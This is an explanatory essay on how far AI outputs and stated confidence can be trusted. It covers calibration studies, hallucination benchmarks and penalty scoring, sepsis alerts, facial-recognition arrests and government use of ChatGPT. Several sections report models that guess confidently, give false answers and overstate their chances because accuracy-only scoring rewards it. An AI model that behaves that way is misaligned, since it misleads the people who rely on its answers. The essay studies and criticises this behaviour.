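Models can be far too confident about harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers dropped 13 entries because they were already solved or badly stated. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs, but its stated probabilities implied that it would settle about 54.

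| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for estimating 50% every time. But its probabilities were still useful for ranking the conjectures. The model settled four of the 17 it rated at 75% or more, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time should start with the highest-rated conjectures, but should not expect the model to settle three out of four.

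The way the model chose the problems probably exaggerates its overconfidence. If a forecaster's estimates are too high for some problems and too low for others, a list of only the problems with high estimates will contain mostly overestimated ones. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 60% claims would still come true 60% of the time on a list chosen this way, so the study does show miscalibration, though the gap might be smaller on a list that somebody else drew up. But anyone who asks a model which problems to attempt will face the same selection effect.

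There are signs of improvement. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from autumn 2026, reports each model's "hallucination rate", which is its number of wrong answers as a share of all its wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. The lowest that Artificial Analysis reported in spring 2026 was 17%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

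Careful models are not always the most knowledgeable. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, at 68%. Its net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. It therefore got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Someone who can easily spot a wrong answer might prefer Claude, while someone who would act on every answer should probably prefer Gemini.

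### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues trace such confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations, to both stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model can learn spelling rules from examples, but it can't work out one stranger's birthday from another's, because some facts follow no pattern. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how many never appear, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the training text contains no errors.

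Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and found that nine used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for declining. The tenth used a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing a falsehood.

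Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so a preference for guessing can end up in the product. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but ranking by accuracy slightly favours o4-mini. The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing in today's models it causes.

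### Making wrong answers cost something

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0. The average score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only when p is above 75%. At 60% confidence, a guess loses 0.6 points on average, and at 90% it gains 0.6. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, answering pays only when p is above L ÷ (1 + L). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

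Kalai and colleagues also want each test question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. No single threshold suits every use, since a wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. A model told the penalty can answer freely when errors matter little and decline more often when they matter a lot. In their 2026 paper, they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

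Benchmarks have only partly adopted this idea. AA-Omniscience's net score takes off one point for each wrong answer, which implies a 50% confidence threshold for answering. The test is also one of nine in Artificial Analysis' overall ranking, the Intelligence Index (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*), but accuracy on it makes up 10% of the total and avoiding hallucinations only 5%, according to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a set of documents and takes off four points for each error, which implies an 80% threshold. But four older, widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, still give no credit for declining to answer, according to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026).

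### How people read a machine's confidence

Even a model with well-calibrated probabilities can mislead people who overestimate how confident machines are. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) tested this in seven experiments at the University of Waterloo and University College London. In the first, 113 participants watched a "person" and a "robot" decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The same formulas generated both sets of choices, so the two were equally accurate and fast. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46.

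The gap remained when the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine a "computer algorithm". It shrank to 63 against 59 when the task was to say which of two countries had more people, and there was no overall difference when it was to name the emotion on a face. This suggests that people infer a machine's confidence from what they think machines are good at. To test this, Colombatto and Fleming first showed participants one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. They then made the two equally accurate, and participants still rated the first as more confident, by 59 to 55.

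It is reasonable to expect more confidence from something you believe is more accurate, but it is a mistake to keep expecting it after seeing that thing do no better than a person. In the first experiment, the gap narrowed as people saw more choices. The expectation also affected what people did in another experiment, where participants who disagreed with an adviser changed their answer more often if they believed the adviser was an algorithm. None of the experiments used a chatbot, whose fluent prose could strengthen the effect, or weaken it if the prose includes frank doubts.

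UC Irvine (2025) reports that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. Mark Steyvers, who led the study, uses the term "calibration gap" for the difference between what the models know and what people think the models know. He and his colleagues also found that changing the models' explanations can help users judge how uncertain an answer is.

People who use AI can also misjudge their own work. Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* reports that participants had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every problem and then estimate how many they had got right. They scored about three points higher than people who had taken the same test earlier without AI. But they typically thought they had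 about 17 right when they had about 13, according to *The ChatGPT confidence gap*.

This is overestimation in Moore and Healy's sense, and some of it might have occurred without ChatGPT, since people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests. AI seems to change who makes the mistake. Normally the weakest performers overestimate themselves most, but *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account from the Helsinki research institute HIIT, reports that this pattern disappeared and that users at all levels overestimated themselves. The participants still did better with ChatGPT than the earlier group had without it, so the study is a reason to check answers rather than to stop using the tool.

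Wrong advice from an AI can also stop people admitting that they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people either worked alone or could consult an AI that was set up to give wrong answers. Those working alone said "I don't know" 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. Those with the AI said it 3% of the time and were right 9% of the time. Paying people for accuracy raised these figures only to 8% and 16%. Because the AI was designed to be wrong, the experiment doesn't show how AI affects accuracy on average. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more worrying, because people who admit they don't know might look for a better source.

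### Declining to answer

One technical remedy is abstention, in which the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. Kalai and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version in which a model answers each question twice and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it declines. The table shows GPT-5's results when the question didn't mention any penalty. The last two columns give the average score per 100 questions.

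| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 49% | 44% | 7% | 49 | −83 |
| Two answers compared | 42% | 14% | 44% | 42 | 0 |

In every 100 questions, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones. That is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a right one. But somebody then has to deal with the 44 questions the model declined, and if nobody is available, the people who asked them get no help. The check also missed 14 wrong answers, because a model that makes the same mistake twice gives matching answers.

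An institution can take a threshold on stated confidence at face value only if the system is right about as often as it claims. If mathematicians had relied on ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra only where it claimed at least a 75% chance, it would still have failed on 13 of the 17 conjectures. An institution can instead use stated confidence to rank answers, and set the threshold from its own records of how often such answers proved right. If answers that a model rates at 95% prove right 80% of the time, the institution can use 95% as its cutoff for 80% reliability.

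Models also don't always act on the confidence they state. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) penalized models for errors, asked for their confidence and let them abstain. The models scored lower than they would have if they had used their stated confidence to decide whether to answer. Developers may be able to train models to do this. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence is at least a given percentage, and otherwise to write that it is not sure. One test removes some of the paragraphs needed to answer a question to see whether the model declines.

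### Giving a set of answers

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It doesn't require the model's own probabilities to be calibrated. A hospital could use it, for example, with software that assigns a probability to each of several diagnoses for a scan.

1. The hospital collects 99 scans with confirmed diagnoses that the developer didn't use to train the software. These are the calibration cases.
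2. For each scan, it calculates a "surprise" score, which is 1 minus the probability the software gave to the correct diagnosis. If the software gave the correct diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.3.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as its cutoff. In general, with n cases and a target of 90%, the position is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Suppose the cutoff is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

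If the software gives a new scan 70% for pneumonia, 18% for a tumour and 12% for tuberculosis, the set of diagnoses contains pneumonia and a tumour. If it gives pneumonia 97%, the set contains only pneumonia. A doctor who sees two diagnoses in the set can quickly tell that the patient needs more tests.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis among the 99 calibration scores. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. The set misses the correct diagnosis only if the score lands in one of the top ten positions, which happens 10% of the time. This holds even if the software is badly overconfident, though poor software will often produce sets too long to be useful.

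The 90% is an average across patients, so the rate can differ between kinds of patients. The sets could be right for 95% of adults and 70% of children, and if a fifth of the patients were children, the overall rate would still be 90%. The 90% is also an average across the different sets of calibration cases that could have been used, so the true rate for a particular cutoff can be higher or lower. With only 99 cases, it will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%. The method is harder to apply to a chatbot because a free-text question has no short list of possible answers.

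The guarantee no longer holds when the new cases differ from the calibration cases. Suppose a second hospital uses the same software and cutoff, but its older scanner produces blurrier images. The new scores are no longer equally likely to take each position, and tend to land near the top. In a quarter of cases, the software now gives the correct diagnosis a probability below 15%, so the sets contain the correct diagnosis only 75% of the time, although the software still labels them as 90% sets. The sets may look no different, because the software can be as confident about a wrong diagnosis on a blurry scan as it was about the right one on a clear scan.

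If the only change were in the mix of patients, and the second hospital knew how the mix had changed, it could give more weight to the calibration cases that resembled its own patients. Reweighting won't work for a new kind of blur that none of the 99 scans had. The hospital would then have to collect confirmed cases from its own scanner and set a new cutoff, and repeat the process if it replaced the scanner.

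## How institutions turn a probable answer into a settled fact

Many institutions rely on somebody else's figure for an AI tool's accuracy instead of testing the tool on their own cases. Doubts about an answer can also get lost as people pass it along. In the United States, hospitals, police departments and a federal cost-cutting team have treated a machine's tentative answer as more certain than it was.

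### Epic's sepsis alerts

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't be sure a patient has sepsis while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had properly tested it.

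Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) found an area of only 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The counts in their paper are enough to fill in this table.

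| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised an alert for 18% of all stays. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, was about 12% (843 of 6,971). An alert therefore raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from the average of 6.6% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to 5.4%. A nurse who assumed a patient was safe because there was no alert would have been relying on almost no information.

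Doctors had also noticed many of these patients without the model's help. Only 183 of the patients it flagged, about one in 38, had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic and the researchers were measuring different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. Wong and colleagues left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in, because an alert is of little use by then. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients. A hospital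 needs to know whether the model will find patients whom its doctors would otherwise miss, and Epic's figure did not measure that.

The model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to a nine-hospital comparison reported in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combines 22 outside tests of five Epic prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model averaged 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The best of the five tools, which predicts whether a patient will deteriorate, averaged 0.79. Three scored below the range Epic had given for them. Epic replied that most of the studies had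 tested its first-generation models.

### The revised model

Epic has a point, because its current sepsis model is better. The company released it in 2022, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The table shows the range across the four systems.

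| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Correct alerts, with a cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model did better at every site and every cutoff. A hospital that dismisses the current tool because of the 2021 result is also too certain. But most of the revised model's alerts are still false, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. The sites also needed very different cutoffs to catch 60% of cases. Michigan had to alert staff at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have missed many more patients.

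The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. Wong and colleagues left them out because the model can't give a reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a cutoff that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

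Once again, hospitals had adopted the model before the evidence came in. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although nobody had yet published a test of it across several outside health systems. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, was more careful. Before the group considered using the revised model, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues ran it on 198,494 visits without showing staff the scores, as they report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). With a cutoff that caught 82% of cases, 11% of alerts were correct. A hospital needs this kind of figure to decide whether it has enough nurses to respond.

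A risk score can have a high area under the curve and still miss most of the people it is meant to identify. *External Validation of Epic* (2026) tested Epic's score for predicting opioid addiction and overdose. The area under the curve was 0.815, but the score flagged only 185 of the 2,362 people who went on to have one of these problems. It ranked patients well, but the cutoff for an alert was so high that very few patients reached it.

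### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In spring 2025 a woman used fake identity cards to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo from one of the cards through Clearview AI, a system that searches billions of pictures collected from the internet. It returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. West Fargo police did not have enough evidence to charge anyone, but they passed the result to Fargo. *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* (Sottile, 2026) reports that Fargo detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched using the surveillance pictures of the woman. Even a correct match would have shown only whose photo was on the card, and a thief can use someone else's photo.

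Fargo police took the case to prosecutors, and on 1 July a judge signed a nationwide warrant. US marshals arrested Lipps two weeks later. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail, although Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* notes that unrelated probation violations may explain part of that time. After officers took her to North Dakota, her lawyer obtained bank records showing she was in Tennessee during the thefts. The authorities dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home, car and belongings, according to the lawsuit described in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*.

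Fargo's police chief admitted in March 2026 that the department had made errors. Under a temporary order, only criminal investigators may now use facial recognition. A unit commander must approve and track each search, and only a state or federal body may run it, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). Lipps is suing the city and the detective for $10 million. They reply that the arrest may have been a mistake but was not illegal, and that investigators did not rely on facial recognition alone. They also acknowledge that the department had no written policy on facial recognition and had not trained its officers to use it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*.

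Prosecutors and a judge had reviewed the case before the arrest, but reviewers can weigh only the doubts recorded in the file. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe an earlier case in which such doubts disappeared. A bank investigator sent a picture of a woman who had defrauded banks in Maryland to a national mailing list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the thief had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. An unexplained search result had given two more police departments a reason to suspect her. Williams spent six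 months in jail before the last charges were dropped.

### Why a large search finds lookalikes

A facial recognition search gives each picture in a database a score for its similarity to the picture of the suspect, and returns those above a cutoff. Suppose that police search a million faces, and that the system wrongly matches one innocent face in 100,000. The expected number of false candidates is

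1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

There is only one culprit, so at most one candidate can be the right person. If the culprit is in the database and the system finds them, a candidate picked at random from the list has a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being that person. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is innocent. A system that correctly rejects 99,999 of every 100,000 innocent faces can therefore produce a list that is almost entirely wrong. Searching ten million faces with the same cutoff would produce about 100 false candidates.

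Police usually start with the highest-scoring candidates, who are more likely than the rest to be the right person, so 9% is not the accuracy of the top match. The example also assumes the system applies a sensible cutoff. According to the ACLU's *Request for Comment on Law Enforcement Agencies' Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), Michigan State Police set their system to return 243 candidates for every search, however low the scores.

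A single error rate can also hide large differences between groups. The ACLU points to an algorithm that found the right person more than 98% of the time in some government tests, but in others it falsely matched Black men more than three times as often as white men. If the rate in the example applied to white men, a search of a million Black men's faces would return more than thirty false candidates instead of ten. Most of the people in the known wrongful arrests are Black, which may reflect biased searching and policing as well as the algorithms' error rates.

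Searches can be much more reliable when police are looking for people they have already identified. In a trial of live facial recognition in Western Australia, police scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The police reported an error rate of 0.0009%, which is the number of wrong alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. The share of alerts that were wrong is more useful to an officer who has just received one, and it was 8 ÷ 209, or about 4%. An officer in Perth would have good reason to check somebody's identity after such an alert, but a detective who has searched the whole internet for an unknown thief has much weaker evidence.

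### Warnings that a match is only a lead

Companies and police departments routinely warn officers that a facial recognition match is a lead, not an identification. In New Jersey, a detective filled out a request form that said so in capital letters, then obtained a warrant for Nijeer Parks by stating that the software had produced a "high profile comparison". Parks spent ten days in jail for a crime he did not commit. In Louisiana, a sheriff's office had signed a contract with Clearview acknowledging that its officers must do further research. To get a warrant, its detective told the judge only that "a credible source" had identified Randal Quran Reid as the suspect. Reid lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana.

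Detroit's police adopted a written policy with a similar warning in September 2019, as Wessler (2024) explains in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*. They wrongly arrested Robert Williams four months later and Porcha Woodruff in 2023. So the police had such a warning on a form, in a contract or in their own policy in at least four of the seven wrongful arrests that the ACLU knew of by April 2024. Some detectives may not have read the warning, and a clause in a contract may never have reached the person who asked for the warrant.

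The warnings also don't specify what kind of further investigation is good enough. In Detroit, police took the further step of showing a witness six photos, including one of the person the software had picked. But the software picks people because they look like the culprit, so if the culprit's photo isn't among the six, the witness may well choose the lookalike.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little such a step can add:

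odds of guilt after the check = odds before × (chance of this result if guilty ÷ chance of this result if innocent).

Each of the eleven candidates on the list starts with odds of 1 to 10. If a witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time, being picked doubles a candidate's odds to 2 to 10, a probability of about 17%. If the detective instead looks for records that place the candidate near the crime, and such records exist for 90% of culprits but only 1% of innocent candidates from around the country, finding them multiplies the original odds by 90, to 90 to 10, a probability of 90%. The percentages are invented, but they show why two checks that both count as "further investigation" can differ so much in value. Lipps' own bank records would have been a good check in her case.

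The ACLU's list of wrongful arrests includes only cases in which warnings failed. It leaves out those in which a detective read the warning, looked further and dropped the lead, as may have happened when West Fargo decided not to charge Lipps. The listed cases therefore show that a warning isn't enough, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings work. Wessler admits that nobody knows why warnings fail, and suggests that deference to computers, poor training and pressure to close cases quickly could all play a part.

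Rules about what evidence police need before an arrest leave less to the detective's judgement. Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit's officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup, and Indiana has passed a similar law. The ACLU's list includes no arrest by Detroit's police since the settlement. That is mildly encouraging, but the city had only three known cases in the five years before, and cases can take years to come to light.

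The ACLU wants to ban police use of face recognition, and more than 20 US jurisdictions have done so. A ban would prevent these arrests but also give up some benefits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. Whether a ban is better than a strict rule depends largely on whether police would follow the rule.

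### Whether a human check corrects the machine

Automation bias is one likely reason these leads went so far. Colombatto and Fleming's participants deferred more to an adviser they believed was an algorithm. In the experiment with an AI set up to give wrong answers, paying people for accuracy helped only a little. That is evidence against the idea that people would catch a machine's mistakes if they had more reason to try. But neither experiment tested detectives or doctors, who have training and can look for other evidence.

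A reviewer can also fail without any bias. The Federation of American Scientists notes that facial recognition systems are often more accurate than people, and that their mistakes tend to come in the hardest cases. Someone comparing two blurry pictures of similar faces may agree with the machine even after a careful, independent review. In Kimberlee Williams' case, for instance, the detectives themselves compared her photo with the suspect's and thought the two women looked alike.

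Human review works better when the reviewer can see the machine's mistake or has evidence the machine lacked. The safety officials who cancelled the Kenwood gun alert had an easy task, because it is easier to see that a boy isn't holding a gun than to see that two strangers with similar faces are different people. Many of the police mistakes would have been just as easy to spot if someone had looked beyond the face. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a recent carjacking, but the woman in the surveillance footage was not visibly pregnant.

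In hospitals, review can fail in the opposite way. If seven out of eight sepsis alerts are false, staff may stop taking them seriously and miss the one that is right. Wong and colleagues called this "alert fatigue" in 2021. The 2026 study suggests suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Telling nurses to trust the system more, or to trust it less, could make things worse. They would do better if they knew that about one alert in eight is right and had a quick way to check each alert.

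### Counting wrongful arrests

We can't tell from the known wrongful arrests how often police make this mistake. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine in March 2026, and the ACLU counted 14 a month later. By September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knew of at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The totals differ because each includes only the cases that whoever compiled it had heard about. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021, but the ACLU only added her to its list in April 2026.

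To calculate an error rate, we would also need to know how many arrests followed a match. New York's police made 2,878 in the first five years they used the technology, but there is no such figure for the whole country. If the national total were 10,000 and the 16 known cases were the only mistakes, the error rate would be 0.16%. If only one mistake in twenty became public, it would be 3.2%. Mistakes can stay hidden because an innocent person may plead guilty, or may never learn that software was involved, since police have sometimes left it out of their warrant applications. Reporters also have little reason to write about correct matches.

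The hospital studies are much better evidence of how often errors happen, because the researchers counted every patient, including those for whom the model raised no alert. They show how often the alerts were wrong, but not how often doctors believed them.

### ChatGPT's labels in Washington

In early 2025, two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds museums, films and scholarship. They asked whether each grant related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Ascher (2026) writes in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* that DOGE adopted the answers wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. ChatGPT's entire analysis of one grant, for a study of how the plastics industry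 had influenced city policy, was "#DEI". ChatGPT also flagged a documentary about the Colfax massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights.

Some of these labels were wrong, but others may have been correct answers to a very broad question. Almost any project about people relates "at all" to some group of them. Even an accurate yes from ChatGPT gave DOGE almost no information about whether a grant was worth funding.

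In May 2026 a federal court ruled that the cuts were unconstitutional, because the government had targeted ideas it disliked and cancelled grants for mentioning a particular race or sex. The government argued that ChatGPT had merely provided context, which the court took to mean "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT" and rejected. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion, so the labels were the government's own. The ruling did not depend on the labels' accuracy, so a flawless classifier with the same instructions would presumably have led to the same result.

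DOGE also used a language model to look for savings in veterans' health care. It asked the model which contracts were not "directly supporting patient care" and treated those as candidates for cancellation. The model apparently flagged some that provided critical safety equipment. It had only the wording of the contracts, which did not show whether a hospital's own staff could do the work instead. After leaving the government, the man who wrote the code said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says".

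### What the law asks of an agency

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, uses the veterans' contracts as an example in his Regulatory Review essay *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. He argues that American law already forbids agencies to rely on an answer just because it sounds sure, as chatbots' answers often do. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must strike down agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". These include decisions in which the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

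Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) should tighten its limit for ozone in the air. ChatGPT recommended lowering it from 70 parts per billion to 60. Before adopting that limit, the EPA would legally have to review the health evidence, compare the effects of several possible limits, including the current one, and explain its choice. Citing ChatGPT would not be enough. ChatGPT can also give reasons for its answer, but Coglianese argues that it draws them from patterns in existing text, not from comparing what each limit would do.

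Coglianese would let an agency rely on an AI tool that it has validated, which means showing that the tool does what it should. For a recurring task, such as sorting thousands of similar applications, officials can check a sample of the tool's decisions and compare its error rate with that of their staff. But the EPA essentially sets one national limit per pollutant, so there is no series of past answers to check. For decisions like this, he thinks an agency has to do the same analysis it would have done without AI.

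Repeated and one-off decisions are less distinct than this suggests. Knight's idea of scoring one person's judgements about unrelated situations also works for a model. An ozone limit depends partly on predictions, such as how many asthma attacks a lower limit would prevent. An agency could test a model on hundreds of similar predictions from past regulations and learn how far to trust its next prediction. It could not score the model's estimate of how much money an avoided asthma attack is worth, because people disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

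A language model could also write the whole analysis, including a comparison of several limits and a list of studies. It would then be harder to tell from the file whether a decision was considered or generated. Ascher suggests that agencies should use these models only as far as responsible officials can properly check the work. This seems a better test than who wrote the first draft, since an official who can't follow a consultant's report can't properly check it either.

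Coglianese applies the same standard to agencies that are too cautious. If a tool has proved better than the people doing the job, he thinks deliberately refusing to use it would "almost certainly" be arbitrary and capricious too. He is predicting how courts would rule, and the ruling would depend a lot on what the tool was better than. Epic's revised sepsis model clearly beats the first version, so a federal hospital that kept the old one would need a good reason, such as the cost of switching. A hospital that used neither would be much easier to defend, because the four-site study didn't test whether patients are more likely to survive when their doctors get the alerts.

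## What testing can establish about a model's behaviour

An agency that validates an AI tool on a sample of cases learns how often the tool failed in that sample. Even if the tool never failed, the agency can't conclude that it never will, because a small sample can easily miss a rare failure.

### Counting clean tests

Suppose a tool fails in a share p of the cases it is used on, and each test is an independent random draw from those cases. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 tests in a row, while one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance. Passing all 300 tests is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 1% or more, but very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

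If a model passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of passing all n tests with a failure rate of p, equal to 5% and solving for p. The table applies the rule to a tool that people use a million times a day.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate left open | Failures a day at that rate |
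|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates, so after 300 tests without a failure the true rate could be 1% or zero. A critic who says the tool will fail 10,000 times a day is as overconfident as a vendor who says it will never fail. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes about 4.7 million tests if one of them fails, instead of 3 million if none do.

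A model can pass every test and still be unreliable. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model, each of which fails 1% of the time, and plans to release any version that passes all 300 tests. There is a 63% chance that at least one will pass by luck. Near-copies of the same test also weaken the evidence. If the 300 tests are ten situations, each in 30 wordings, and the wording makes no difference, the developer has in effect run ten tests. Passing all ten still leaves open a failure rate of up to 26%.

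*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, estimates how much driving it would take to show that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

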